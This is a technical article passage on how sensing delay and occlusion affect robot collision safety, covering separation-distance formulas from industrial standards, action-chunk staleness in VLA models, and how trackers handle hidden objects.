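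In *LACART* (Lopes, Shivam and Paiva, 2026), an overhead camera tracks a 1:43 scale model racing car, and the control loop runs at 25 Hz, or every 40 ms. On average, capturing the image takes 7 ms, processing it 27 ms, and sending the position over the network 28 ms, so the position is 62 ms old when it arrives. If a new one arrives every 40 ms, the car uses positions up to 102 ms old. At 1 m/s, it travels 6 cm in 62 ms and 10 cm in 102 ms. Lopes and colleagues note that 62 ms is an average, not an upper limit. The real car occasionally hit the edge of the track, which they attribute to steering limits and delays.

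Standard tracking scores don't penalize late results. In *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020), Mengtian Li, Yu-Xiong Wang and Deva Ramanan proposed a score that does, called streaming accuracy. It compares the true positions at every moment with the system's latest finished output. A slow detector loses points because its boxes trail behind the moving objects. The best detector under this score was neither the fastest nor the most accurate, and adding tracking and forecasting improved the results.

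Li, Wang and Ramanan also found that a detector can sometimes reduce its delay by waiting briefly before it starts on the next image. For example, a detector might need 60 ms per image while the camera delivers one every 33 ms. If the detector starts on the newest available image as soon as it is free, that image is often already well out of date, and the estimates in use have an average age of 103 ms and a maximum of 147 ms. If the detector instead waits 7 ms for a fresh image each time, the average falls to 93 ms and the maximum to 127 ms.

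### How much distance a delay costs

Consider a mobile robot and a person moving straight towards each other, at speeds v_r and v_h. The robot should stop before they touch, even if the person keeps walking. Let T be the whole delay from the measurement to the start of braking, including the age of the oldest estimate the robot may use. Let a be the robot's deceleration. The robot needs enough distance for three movements:

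- During the delay, both keep moving, so the gap shrinks by (v_r + v_h) × T.
- While braking, the robot travels another v_r² / 2a.
- Braking takes v_r / a seconds, during which the person covers v_h × v_r / a.

The required separation is the sum:

d = (v_r + v_h) × T + v_r² / 2a + v_h × v_r / a

For a robot at 1.5 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s², and a person at 1.6 m/s, the distances are:

| Movement | T = 200 ms | T = 50 ms |
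|---|---|---|
| Both, during the delay | 0.62 m | 0.16 m |
| Robot, while braking | 0.56 m | 0.56 m |
| Person, while the robot brakes | 1.20 m | 1.20 m |
| Required separation | 2.38 m | 1.92 m |

Each 100 ms of delay adds 31 cm to the distance the robot needs to keep from a person. Even with no delay, that distance would be 1.76 m, mainly because the person keeps walking during the 0.75 seconds the robot takes to stop. Doubling the deceleration to 4 m/s² would save 88 cm, more than the 62 cm saved by removing a 200 ms delay. Once the delay is down to 50 ms, better brakes may therefore shorten the distance more than a faster tracker would.

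Delay accounts for a larger share of the required separation when a robot arm moves slowly, because braking distance falls with the square of the robot's speed while the distance lost to delay falls only in proportion to it. Suppose that an arm moves at 30 cm/s towards a glass that slides towards it at 20 cm/s, with a delay of 250 ms and the same deceleration of 2 m/s². The gap shrinks by 12.5 cm during the delay and by another 5 cm during the 0.15 seconds of braking, including the movement of the glass. The delay therefore causes 70% of the required separation. The distances are much shorter than for the mobile robot, but a kitchen table also has much less free space.

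### Turning a delay into a speed limit

Often the distance is fixed and the speed is not. A person may step out from behind a shelf 2 m away, or a sensor may only see 2 m ahead. Solving the separation formula for the robot's speed gives the highest speed at which it can still stop in time:

v_r = √(u² + 2a × (d − v_h × T)) − u, where u = v_h + a × T

With a distance of 2 m and the same person and brakes as before, the limits are:

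| Delay T | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 50 ms | 1.55 m/s |
| 200 ms | 1.27 m/s |
| 500 ms | 0.80 m/s |
| 1 s | 0.22 m/s |
| 1.25 s | 0 |

At 1.25 seconds, the person covers the whole 2 m before the robot responds, so only a robot that is standing still satisfies the condition. The limit is much higher for stationary obstacles, where v_h is zero and a robot with a one-second delay could drive at 1.46 m/s. A slow detector may therefore be adequate for walls and furniture but far too slow for people.

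The calculation assumes that the robot must stop completely. A control barrier function instead limits the approach speed continuously, and a later section adds the effect of delay to the function's safety margin.

### The formulas in industrial standards

Factories use the same calculation with extra terms for the sensor. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share space with people, covers speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows down or stops before a person can reach it. The specification defines a protective separation distance with six terms:

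S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

| Term | Meaning | Example with a 200 ms reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | distance the person covers until the robot has stopped | 1.52 m |
| S_r | distance the robot covers during the reaction time | 0.30 m |
| S_s | distance the robot covers while stopping | 0.56 m |
| C | intrusion distance, how far a body part can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | depends on the sensor |
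| Z_d | uncertainty in the person's measured position | depends on the sensor |
| Z_r | uncertainty in the robot's position | depends on the robot |

The first three terms group the earlier distances differently but still add up to 2.38 m. The other three cover measurement. If the sensor can misplace a person by 10 cm, the distance rises to 2.48 m before adding the intrusion distance and the uncertainty in the robot's position. Where speeds change during the stop, the specification adds up the movement over time instead of multiplying a constant speed by the time.

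Since 2016, these formulas have moved into a binding annex of ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for installing industrial robots, as *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains. The company that installs the robot must also state the response time of each safety function in the instruction handbook. The standard excludes domestic settings, so it doesn't bind the maker of a kitchen robot, although the same physics applies.

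A simpler formula comes from ISO 13855, which deals with the placement of light curtains, laser scanners and other protective devices around machinery:

S = K × T + C

K is the speed of the approaching person or body part, T is the time from detection until the machine has stopped, and C is the intrusion distance. The formula has no term for the robot's movement because S is measured from the edge of a fixed danger zone that the machine never leaves. With K = 1.6 m/s and T = 0.95 seconds, the device must be at least 1.52 m plus C from that zone. In the 2010 edition, C is 128 mm for a vertical light curtain that detects objects 30 mm wide, because a hand can reach some way through the beams before it blocks one. The same edition raises K to 2 m/s for distances under half a metre, where a quick movement of the arm matters more than walking.

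A larger protective distance isn't always better for production. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) studies two factory cells in which a laser scanner monitors the floor. The robot runs at full speed while people stay outside an outer boundary, slows proportionally as they come closer, and stops when they cross an inner boundary. A larger inner zone permits a higher speed, but people just walking past trigger more stops. Shrinking the zone reduces those stops, but the separation formula then requires the robot to move more slowly unless it can brake harder.

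Bajrami and colleagues used a camera to record where people walked over several shifts. They then replayed these paths against different zone sizes and chose the size that lost the least working time. In one cell, the recommended safety distance was 1.44 m instead of 1.74 m. Across both cells, productivity rose by 9% on average. The camera only informs this choice, and a safety engineer must approve the new zone. The laser scanner still stops the robot, so a tracking error can lead to a poor recommendation but can't disable the protection. The participating companies would not have allowed the installation otherwise.

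### Why averages mislead

T in these formulas has to be a delay that the system practically never exceeds. Suppose that a tracker takes 50 ms for 99 images out of 100 and 500 ms for the other. The average is 55 ms, but at 20 images a second, the slow case occurs every five seconds. A robot and a person approaching each other at a combined 3.1 m/s get 1.55 m closer in 500 ms, compared with 16 cm in 50 ms. Even a delay that one image in a thousand exceeds is exceeded every 50 seconds.

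Slow cases often occur when several programs share a processor. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, give timings for a mobile robot whose safety filter runs on the same computer as a segmentation model. The filter takes 40 ms on average, well within the robot's 100 ms control period, but the standard deviation is 150 ms, so at least one run must have taken about half a second or longer. A designer who looked only at the average would have missed this delay. The paper doesn't give its cause.

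A robot can guard against late results by checking the age of each estimate and enforcing the limit that its separation distance assumes. If that limit is 150 ms, the robot should slow down as soon as its newest estimate is older than that.

#### Delays between action chunks

VLA models add another kind of uneven delay because they produce actions in chunks. Wen and colleagues define observation staleness as the average time between taking an image and executing an action computed from it. They compare three ways to run the model:

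- In synchronous execution, the robot stops while the model computes, then executes H actions.
- In lazy asynchronous execution, the model computes the next chunk during the last few actions of the current one, so the robot doesn't stop.
- In continuous asynchronous execution, the model starts on a new image as soon as it finishes the last one.

If the model's latency is L control steps, the average staleness is (H − 1)/2 + L steps for the first two methods and (3L − 1)/2 for the third. The table applies these formulas to a latency of 100 ms, a control rate of 20 Hz and chunks of five executed actions. It also gives the age of the image used to compute the last action before a new chunk starts.

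| Execution | Average staleness | Oldest image | Pause per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 200 ms | 300 ms | 100 ms |
| Lazy asynchronous | 200 ms | 300 ms | none |
| Continuous asynchronous | 125 ms | 150 ms | none |

Someone who used the average as T would underestimate the delay of the first two methods by a third.

The lazy method has the same staleness as the synchronous one, so comparing them isolates the effect of the pauses. In one simulated task, the arm drops a package into a basket moving at 10 cm/s. At 200 ms of latency, switching from synchronous to lazy execution raised the success rate of the model π0.5 from 48.5% to 81.5%. The pauses had cut the arm's average approach speed by 34%, so the arm fell behind the basket.

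Fresh images matter more when the task needs precision. To place a bowl on a moving plate, the arm has to hit a zone only 3 cm wide, and a plate at 10 cm/s moves 2 cm in 200 ms. Continuous execution succeeded 70.0% of the time with a plate moving at 12.5 cm/s and a latency of 50 ms. Synchronous execution succeeded only 51.5% of the time at that speed, even with no latency, because it used a new image only once every five steps. Continuous execution loses this advantage as the latency approaches the length of the executed chunk, here 250 ms.

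Wen and colleagues also found that latency has much the same effect as a faster target. Their model multiplies the target's speed by a factor that depends on staleness and pauses:

factor = 1 + A × (relative increase in staleness) + B × (pause steps per executed action)

They fit A and B for each model and task. For π0.5 and the plate, A is 0.33 and B is 0.32. In synchronous execution, a latency of 100 ms doubles the staleness from 100 to 200 ms and adds two pause steps per five actions, so the factor is 1 + 0.33 + 0.13 = 1.46. A plate moving at 10 cm/s is then about as difficult as one moving at 14.6 cm/s without latency. Across π0.5's four tasks, the predicted success rates were typically off by 5.7 percentage points. For another model, GR00T N1.7, some fitted values were negative, probably because that model already performed poorly when the target started in an unfamiliar place.

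A safety filter with its own tracker checks each action against the latest tracked position, so it doesn't rely on the older images used to plan the action chunk. But if the policy acts on old images, the filter will have to correct dangerous commands more often.

#### Computing new actions when the scene changes

Without a separate safety filter, avoiding an obstacle depends entirely on how soon the policy processes a new image. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *React When You Need To*, tested this with a real arm whose VLA model outputs actions in chunks of 50, or 1.7 seconds of motion. They added a small network that compares the current image with the one used to compute the current chunk, up to 15 times a second. If two comparisons in a row show a significant change, the VLA model immediately starts computing a new chunk, which takes about 170 ms. Otherwise the arm executes most of the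 existing chunk.

In one test, the arm had to pick up a cube and carry it to a plate while a person repeatedly moved a hand into its path. The table shows the success rates over 20 attempts at each stage.

| When the model computes a new chunk | Picks up the cube | Avoids the moving hand |
|---|---|---|
| After finishing the last chunk, with the arm stopped | 100% | 0% |
| 45 steps after the previous computation | 100% | 0% |
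| 5 steps after the previous computation | 15% | 90% |
| Immediately after the previous computation | 0% | 95% |
| When the scene changes | 100% | 100% |

Computing new chunks constantly made the arm quick to react but ruined its grasp. The arm had to merge each new chunk with the old one, and small inconsistencies between them pushed the gripper against the cube. Triggering new chunks only when needed avoided this problem.

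Twenty successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%. The comparison network and the VLA model also run alternately on one graphics card, so nothing checks the scene while the VLA model computes. If a hand appears just after a computation starts, the system needs about 170 ms to finish it, 130 ms for two comparisons and another 170 ms to compute the new chunk, or 470 ms in total. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers 75 cm in that time. Event triggering shortens the typical reaction time, but it is no substitute for a safety filter whose delay is short and reliable.

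### Compensating for delay

If a measurement's age is known, the system can correct for much of the obstacle's movement since it was taken. To make the age accurate, the camera should record the time of the exposure, because a timestamp added when the image reaches the computer leaves out the transfer time. On the robots in Wei and colleagues' tests, that would leave out about 125 ms, in which a person walks 20 cm. If the camera and the robot use different computers, their clocks also have to agree. A clock error of 50 ms makes the system predict the obstacle's position 50 ms too far ahead or not far enough.

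The tracker can then use its motion model to predict where the obstacle will be when the robot acts. The prediction has to cover the delays still to come, such as the time needed to send the command. A glass sliding at 20 cm/s moves 5 cm during a total delay of 250 ms, and the filter should use the position it reaches after that delay.

Wei and colleagues apply the idea inside a learned policy. A small network predicts how the object will move over the next four action steps of 100 ms each, enough to cover the measured 375 ms. The method draws this motion onto the current image as coloured arrows. The policy receives the image and the robot's expected position, and computes actions for the moment when the robot will execute them. Generating a complete future image with a video model would take seconds. The method more than doubled the success rate in several fast tasks, including taking a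 hammer from a person's hand and intercepting the toy car.

Correcting with newer data can work better than predicting from old data. Agouzoul compared four methods of handling delay in simulation, and A2C2 performed best at most delays. It uses a small network to adjust every action based on the latest observation while the large model is still computing. With a delay of eight control steps, A2C2 solved more than 90% of a set of physics tasks, compared with less than 40% for a policy without delay compensation. In robot arm tasks with a delay of 20 steps, it succeeded about 58% of the time, compared with 10 to 12% for the uncompensated policy. A safety filter with a fast tracker similarly uses new data to correct actions while a slower model computes.

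A third method, VLASH, predicts where the robot itself will be and must be trained for a range of delays. In the physics tasks, training for delays of up to 15 steps instead of four improved performance when the delay was six steps or more, but reduced it by nearly ten percentage points at short delays. A robot with a variable network connection would have to accept worse performance at either short or long delays.

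#### When prediction makes matters worse

Without prediction, the position error caused by a delay is the object's speed multiplied by the delay. With prediction, it is the error in the estimated velocity multiplied by the delay. Prediction therefore helps only if the velocity error is smaller than the object's speed.

This condition often fails for stationary objects. If noise gives a motionless glass an estimated velocity of 10 cm/s, a prediction over 375 ms shifts its estimated position by almost 4 cm. The condition also fails when an object changes direction. If a hand moving at 1 m/s stops just after the measurement, the predicted position is 20 cm wrong after 200 ms, while the measured position is still correct. If the hand reverses instead, the prediction is wrong by 40 cm and the old measurement by 20 cm.

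Acceleration makes long predictions especially unreliable because its effect on position grows with the square of time. If a person speeds up at 3 m/s², a constant-velocity prediction is off by 6 cm after 200 ms and by 1.5 m after a second. The most dangerous errors place the obstacle further from the robot than it is. A conservative filter can keep the robot clear of both the last measured position and the predicted one, but the robot will then make some unnecessary detours.

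*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) goes further and describes a system that computes every place a person's body could reach before the robot has stopped, rather than relying on a single predicted position. The computation assumes fixed upper limits on the measurement error and the delay, and a maximum speed for the person, for example 1.6 m/s. In each control cycle, the robot checks its next movement followed by a complete stop. It makes the movement only if it could not hit the person hard enough to injure them during this sequence. Otherwise it carries out the last stop that passed the check.

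With a delay of 50 ms and a robot that stops in 150 ms, the person's possible positions extend beyond the measured ones by 32 cm plus the measurement error. The result still holds if the person turns or reverses, but not if a measurement arrives later than the assumed limit. This method therefore depends on a reliable maximum delay even more than simple prediction does.

#### Late measurements

A tracker that combines several sensors may receive measurements out of order. If a camera detection takes 150 ms to arrive and a radar reading takes 20 ms, the tracker will already have used newer radar readings by the time it receives the detection. Treating the detection as current would pull the track of a walking person back towards a position 24 cm behind the true one. Discarding every late detection avoids this error but loses the information they contain.

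A better method is to store the track's recent states and measurements. When a late detection arrives, the tracker returns to the state at the time of the exposure, applies the detection, and repeats the updates that followed. With a Kalman filter, repeating them takes very little computing time. The tracker still has to discard detections older than its stored history.

### When latency sets the limit

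For fast drones, sensing latency can matter surprisingly little. Mandaokar and Rinner calculated how fast a drone can fly towards a stationary obstacle and still move aside in time:

v_max = R / (t + 2√(r / a))

R is the distance at which the sensor detects the obstacle, t is the latency, r is the sideways distance the drone has to move and a is its sideways acceleration. For a detection distance of 2 m, a sideways distance of 0.8 m and an acceleration of 10 m/s², the speed limit is 3.38 m/s with a camera latency of 26 ms and 3.49 m/s with a latency of 7 ms. Cutting the latency by almost three quarters raises the limit by only 3%, because moving aside takes 570 ms in either case. With a latency of 500 ms, the limit would drop to 1.88 m/s.

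The real drone needs about 14 ms to process each radar reading. The tracker then typically takes another 61 ms to decide that the obstacle is a threat, and the evasive movement takes 330 ms. At the highest closing speed in the tests, 14.6 m/s, a ball gets almost 6 m closer in that time. Processing the radar data accounts for only 20 cm of that. Detecting the ball from further away or accelerating harder would help more than a faster processor.

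At the other extreme, Ravichandran and colleagues tested a mobile robot that uses a vision-language model to identify from camera images what is dangerous in its current setting, such as the area around a wet-floor sign. Because the model is slow, they limited the robot to 0.35 m/s. They assumed that each assessment takes about three seconds and that the robot starts at least 4 m from any undetected hazard. The robot takes 11.4 seconds to cover that distance, which is enough time for three assessments. From a detection rate of 75% per assessment, they calculated that at least 90% of journeys should be safe.

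But the appendix of the same paper lists an average of 4.37 seconds for the model, plus 0.75 seconds to locate the hazards in space. At 0.35 m/s, the robot can therefore complete only two assessments within 4 m. If the assessments were independent, the chance of missing a hazard every time would rise from 1.6% to 6.3%. The robot would have to slow to 0.26 m/s to fit in three. In two of the 60 simulated runs, the model recognised the relevant hazard in a later image, but too late to prevent the unsafe behaviour.

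The robot can tolerate a delay of several seconds for signs, cones and grass because they stay in place. But a person walks 7 m in the average time the model takes to make an assessment, so the robot needs a separate, much faster tracker for people.

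## What happens to an estimate when the object is hidden

An occlusion can last much longer than the delays discussed so far, which are fractions of a second. Until it ends, no measurement corrects the obstacle's track, but the safety filter still needs a position at every control step. The designer therefore has to decide what the tracker should supply in the meantime.

### What can hide an object

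| Situation | What the tracker receives | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Something covers part of the object | a detection of the visible part, often with a low score | a shifted position and a false velocity |
| Another object covers all of it | nothing | the track drifts, or the tracker deletes it |
| The robot's own arm covers it | nothing, often just as the arm gets close | the filter loses the obstacle when a collision is most likely |
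| Two tracked objects cross | one detection for two tracks | an identity switch |
| The object has never been in view | nothing, and no track exists | the filter has no limit for it |

A partial view can corrupt a track just before the object disappears. Suppose an arm moves between the camera and a stationary glass from the left, covering the glass's full 8 cm width within 0.4 seconds. If the detector draws its box around only the visible part, the centre of the box moves 4 cm to the right, at 10 cm/s. A tracker that coasts on this false velocity for two seconds puts the glass 24 cm too far to the right. The arm is moving in the same direction, so the filter lets it continue towards the real glass.

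Real systems show a similar bias. The racing system in *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* mostly detects the rear of a car ahead and the front of a car behind. During one overtake, its estimate of the other car's position was off by up to 84 cm along the track.

Occlusion by the robot itself is the easiest kind to recognise, because software can calculate from the joint angles which part of the image the arm covers. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) describes a robot that pushes objects aside to reach a target. Its tracker stores whether each object is visible and how long ago the camera last detected it. When an object is hidden, the learned policy receives these two values, with zeros in place of the object's geometry. A safety filter can't use this method directly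 because it needs an actual position. Park and colleagues' filter has a special rule for arm occlusion, which a later section describes.

Vehicles have the same problem. *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes blind spots caused by parts of the vehicle itself, such as a windscreen pillar, from those caused by other road users. Extra sensors on the vehicle can reduce the first kind, but they often can't detect what is behind a truck. The racing car's rear wing blocks its lidars' view backwards, so only one camera and one radar can track a car behind it.

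When two people cross, the tracker may have to continue one of the tracks from predictions alone until the detector separates the two people again. The predicted positions lead to the right matches between tracks and detections if both people walked straight on, but make the wrong matches more likely if they met and turned back.

### One track from disappearance to return

Suppose the 8 cm glass slides along the table at 20 cm/s and passes behind a cereal box 20 cm wide. The box hides it completely for 0.6 seconds, or 12 frames at 20 Hz.

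In the first of these frames, the detector returns nothing, so the track has no match. The Kalman filter coasts, moving the estimate by 1 cm per frame, and the tracker starts counting missed frames. SORT deletes the track after one missed frame. *Immortal Tracker* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that trackers for cars typically wait for fewer than five, which would be less than 250 ms at this frame rate. With either limit, the track would be deleted while the glass is still behind the box. ByteTrack's limit of 30 frames is long enough to avoid this.

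If the tracker has kept the track and the glass kept its speed, the glass reappears close to the predicted position and the tracker matches it to its old track. If the glass slowed down or turned behind the box, the predicted and detected bounding boxes may overlap too little to match. The tracker then starts a new track without a velocity estimate and keeps predicting positions for the old one, so it reports an obstacle that doesn't exist. The tracker may also assign the glass's track to another object, such as a hand reaching around the box, if that object appears closer to the predicted position.

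Mohammed, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking the Unseen* that a better motion model, whether a Kalman filter, a particle filter or a neural network, only delays the moment when the predicted box stops overlapping the object. Their surveillance tracker therefore also compares a returning object's appearance with stored views, using a network that separates the object's visible parts from whatever covers the rest. On OVIS, a public set of videos with heavy occlusion, the tracker made 12.8% fewer identity switches than OccluTrack, an earlier tracker designed for long occlusions.

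The number of identity switches doesn't show how long each error lasts. *FC-Track* (2026) therefore also measures how many consecutive frames a tracker keeps a wrong identity before it recovers or drops the track. The duration matters because, in a robot that runs 20 control steps per second, a one-frame error affects one step, while a three-second error affects 60.

Early deletion causes most identity switches in car tracking. Wang, Chen and colleagues analysed the tracker CenterPoint on the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recorded drives. In 2,890 of CenterPoint's 2,891 vehicle identity switches, it had dropped a track and started a second one for the same vehicle. *SimpleTrack* (2021) reduced these switches by 86% for vehicles and 70% for pedestrians, but they still made up 88% and 72% of the remaining switches.

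### How fast the error grows

A coasting track's position after t seconds is the last estimated position plus the last estimated velocity multiplied by t. Its error is therefore the original position error plus the velocity error multiplied by t. If the two are uncorrelated, their variances add:

σ(t)² = σ_p² + σ_v² × t²

Here σ_p and σ_v are the standard deviations of the position and velocity errors when the object disappeared. The formula assumes that the real velocity stays constant. An unmodelled acceleration a adds another error of ½ × a × t². For a position error of 2 cm, a velocity error of 10 cm/s and an acceleration of 1 m/s², the errors are:

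| Time hidden | Standard deviation at constant velocity | Added error from acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 3.2 cm | 3.1 cm |
| 0.5 s | 5.4 cm | 12.5 cm |
| 1 s | 10 cm | 50 cm |
| 2 s | 20 cm | 2 m |

The error from acceleration is about the same size as the standard deviation for the first quarter of a second, but ten times as large after two seconds. The uncertainty estimate from a constant-velocity filter is then far too small. An acceleration of 1 m/s² is modest for a person starting to walk or a glass being pushed.

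A Kalman filter can allow for acceleration through its noise term Q, but the usual form of Q underestimates the error when an object accelerates steadily. It treats acceleration as random and independent from one step to the next, so accelerations in opposite directions largely cancel out. Including random accelerations of 1 m/s² at 20 Hz raises the standard deviation of the position estimate after two seconds from 20 cm to 42 cm. A steady acceleration of 1 m/s² over the same period produces an error of 2 m, almost five times the standard deviation. A safety margin of three standard deviations would be only 1.25 m.

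Knowing where objects usually go can slow this growth. The racing system assigns each car a typical path around the track with a speed for each point, and its predictions gradually approach that speed. The estimate for a hidden car therefore slows down before a corner, as a real car would. These predictions are wrong when a car breaks down or its driving software brakes unexpectedly. In one case of abrupt braking, the estimated speed was off by up to 5 m/s and took about 1.75 seconds to recover, even though the other car was in view.

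#### OC-SORT's analysis and repairs

Cao and colleagues analyse the same growth for video and use the result to design a tracker called OC-SORT. A velocity computed from two consecutive detections, each with an error variance of σ², has a variance of 2σ² when time is counted in frames. After T frames without a detection, the position has a variance of:

2 × T² × σ²

The OC-SORT paper gives the example of pedestrians about 50 pixels wide and 300 pixels tall. It says that with an error of 1 pixel, an occlusion of ten frames can shift the estimate by as much as the pedestrian's size. But the paper's formula gives a standard deviation of √2 × 10 = 14 pixels, less than a third of the pedestrian's width. Two boxes 50 pixels wide and 14 pixels apart still have an IoU of 0.56, well above OC-SORT's matching threshold of 0.3. The standard deviation reaches 50 pixels only after 35 frames, or 1.2 seconds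 of ordinary video.

The formula covers only measurement noise, but changes in motion can cause larger errors. People in the MOT17 training videos move an average of 1.9 pixels sideways per frame. If a person moving at that speed stops behind someone else, the coasting track is 19 pixels ahead of them after ten frames, even without measurement noise.

OC-SORT adds three repairs to SORT:

- Re-update: When a lost track matches a detection again, the tracker draws a straight line from the last detection before the gap to the new one. It then reruns the Kalman filter with points on this line as measurements. If the glass travelled only 5 cm during a one-second gap, the line pulls its estimated speed from 20 cm/s towards 5 cm/s, so the next prediction doesn't overshoot.
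- Momentum: When the tracker compares tracks with detections, it adds a penalty if a match would require a sharp change of direction. It calculates directions from actual detections three frames apart, because their errors don't accumulate as those of coasted positions do.
- Recovery: After the normal matching, the tracker compares each unmatched track's last detected position with the leftover detections. This helps if the object stopped while something covered it.

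On the DanceTrack validation videos, re-update raised the HOTA score from 47.8 to 48.5, and the momentum term raised it further to 52.1. On MOT17, where people mostly walk in straight lines, re-update added 1.4 points, and the momentum term and recovery together added 0.2. Recovery made almost no difference on either dataset.

All of these repairs depend on a new detection. When the object reappears, they improve its velocity estimate and more often give it the right identity, but they don't improve the position that the safety filter uses during the occlusion. They therefore can't prevent the arm from hitting the glass while the glass is still hidden behind the box.

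### Holding, coasting, enlarging or deleting

During the occlusion, the system can respond in four basic ways. The table uses the glass sliding at 20 cm/s.

| Response | What the filter avoids after 2 s | Motion that makes it unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last position | the place where the glass disappeared | the glass keeps moving towards the robot's path |
| Coast | a place 40 cm further along | the glass stops in the robot's path or turns back into it |
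| Enlarge the occupied region | everywhere the glass could have reached at an assumed top speed | the glass moves faster than that |
| Delete the track | nothing | none needed, since even a stationary glass can be in the way |

The simplest response is to hold the last estimate, which works for objects that nobody touches. *AWAM* (2026) describes a robot arm that builds a memory of the scene at the start of a task and uses it to find objects that its cameras can't see, such as a block behind a box. Live camera images still provide the main feedback, but they don't update the memory during the task, so parts of it become outdated when objects move substantially.

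*Object Permanence Filter for Robust Tracking with Interactive Robots* (2024) combines holding and coasting, and runs at 100 Hz. When a measurement is missing, the method checks whether a neighbouring object could be blocking the view. It also uses the missing object's recent positions to check whether it was moving before the occlusion. If so, the method predicts its motion and updates the uncertainty until a new measurement arrives. If a glass was standing still when it disappeared, its estimated position stays the same, which is wrong if someone then pushes it.

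Enlarging the region is the only response that can cover every direction of motion, but the region soon takes up a lot of space. For a person who could walk at 1.6 m/s, it extends 3.2 m beyond the last position after two seconds. For a glass with an assumed top speed of 10 cm/s, it extends 20 cm, which still leaves room to work on a large table.

As the region that may contain the hidden object grows, it affects a control barrier function in the same way as an approaching obstacle. Once the arm is at the edge of the required clearance, it has to retreat as fast as the region grows. It therefore often makes sense to end the occlusion instead, for example by moving the arm out of the camera's view before the region becomes too large.

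Deleting a hidden obstacle's track just because a timer has run out is hard to justify in a safety system. The camera can't see the space, so the absence of a detection doesn't prove that it is empty.

### Telling a hidden object from one that has gone

Keeping every track also causes problems. If someone takes the glass away, the robot shouldn't keep avoiding the empty place. The tracker needs to determine whether it would have been able to detect the glass if it were still there.

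Probability theory gives a simple rule for this. Let P_D be the probability that the detector finds the object if it is still there. After a missed detection, the odds that the object still exists change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (1 − P_D)

Suppose the tracker is 95% certain that the glass exists, or odds of 19 to 1. If the glass should be in plain view and the detection probability P_D is 0.9, one miss reduces the odds to 1.9 to 1, a probability of 66%. A second miss reduces the probability to 16%. If something blocks the view and P_D is 0.05, each miss is only weak evidence that the glass is gone, and the probability is still 92% after ten misses.

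A fixed probability of detection (P_D) can't make this distinction. *Occlusion-Aware Multi-Object Tracking via Expected Probability of Detection* compares its method with a basic filter that sets P_D to 0.529 for every pedestrian, the average for one detector on the MOT17 training videos. With that value, four missed frames, or 0.13 seconds of video, are enough to lower a track's probability of existence from 95% to below the 50% needed for output.

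The method instead calculates a separate detection probability (P_D) for each pedestrian in every frame. It estimates how much of the pedestrian's box other people cover, then converts the visible share into P_D with a curve measured on real detections. Because the other people's positions are also uncertain, and some of those people may not exist, the method averages over the possibilities instead of relying on a single best estimate.

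The table compares the number of occluded pedestrians tracked in three videos from a fixed camera. Each pedestrian in each frame counts in proportion to the hidden fraction of their bounding box.

| Video | SORT | Filter with fixed P_D | Filter with expected P_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOT17-02 | 834 | 1,007 | 2,007 |
| MOT17-04 | 3,409 | 3,801 | 4,137 |
| MOT17-09 | 221 | 388 | 723 |

The method roughly doubled the number in two of the videos compared with the fixed value. False positives rose from 493 to 914 in the first video, from 1,398 to 1,569 in the second and from 43 to 69 in the third. Many came from tracks that the filter kept even though their predicted positions had drifted away from the real person. An unnecessary detour is usually less serious than a missed obstacle, so this trade-off is reasonable.

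Speed is a bigger obstacle, because calculating the probabilities took a median of 186 to 304 ms per frame on a laptop, or four to six control steps at 20 Hz. A simpler version might run much faster on a robot arm, which has fewer objects to compare and accurate measurements of its own position. The method also accounts only for people hiding other people, so a version for robots would have to add furniture, walls and the robot's own arm.

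The same reasoning can keep an enlarged region from filling the whole table. If the camera clearly sees an empty patch of table, the glass isn't there, so the filter only has to avoid places that the glass could have reached and the camera can't see. This relies on the sensor detecting the glass whenever it is in view, so a transparent glass or a noisy depth image can make the region too small.

#### Tracks that never expire

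Immortal Tracker shows that a tracker can perform better if it never deletes a track. It matches detected 3D boxes to predicted ones, and when a track has no match, it keeps predicting the object's position indefinitely. It stores positions in fixed world coordinates rather than relative to the moving lidar, so a parked car's track stays in place while the vehicle carrying the lidar drives past.

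Using the same detections as CenterPoint, Immortal Tracker reduced vehicle identity switches from 2,891 to 114. Of the remaining switches, one came from confusing two vehicles. The other 113 occurred when one vehicle received two tracks, probably because it reappeared too far from its predicted position. The method helped less with pedestrians. Compared with a baseline that used the same motion model and matching but deleted unmatched tracks after two frames, it reduced the mismatch rate on the validation drives from 0.94% to 0.26% for pedestrians and from 0.25% to 0.01% for vehicles.

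The drives last only 20 seconds each, so the results don't show how the method behaves over hours, as old tracks accumulate. Like ByteTrack, Immortal Tracker leaves unmatched tracks out of its output, so a robot would have to read them separately, along with their age and uncertainty.

### Learned object permanence

A Kalman filter can't predict that a ball under a cup will move when someone moves the cup. Developmental psychologists use the term "object permanence" for the understanding that hidden objects continue to exist, and some neural networks learn a version of it from video. Early systems such as OPNet and PermaTrack learned from videos labelled with the positions of hidden objects. RAM needed labels only for visible objects.

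Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2026), in *iSEE*, use no labels. Their model represents each object with a "slot", a list of numbers that has separate parts for appearance and position. In each frame, the model measures how strongly the image matches each slot and compares the result with that slot's earlier results. A sharp drop near the object's last position indicates an occlusion. The model then freezes the appearance part, so that whatever is in front of the object can't overwrite it, but keeps updating the position.

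When an object is hidden, the model estimates its position by following the image content at the object's last known position. If a cone covers a ball and then slides away, the ball's estimated position moves with the cone. The model learns this behaviour from cases where the object reappears, because the object's actual position then shows how accurate the estimate was.

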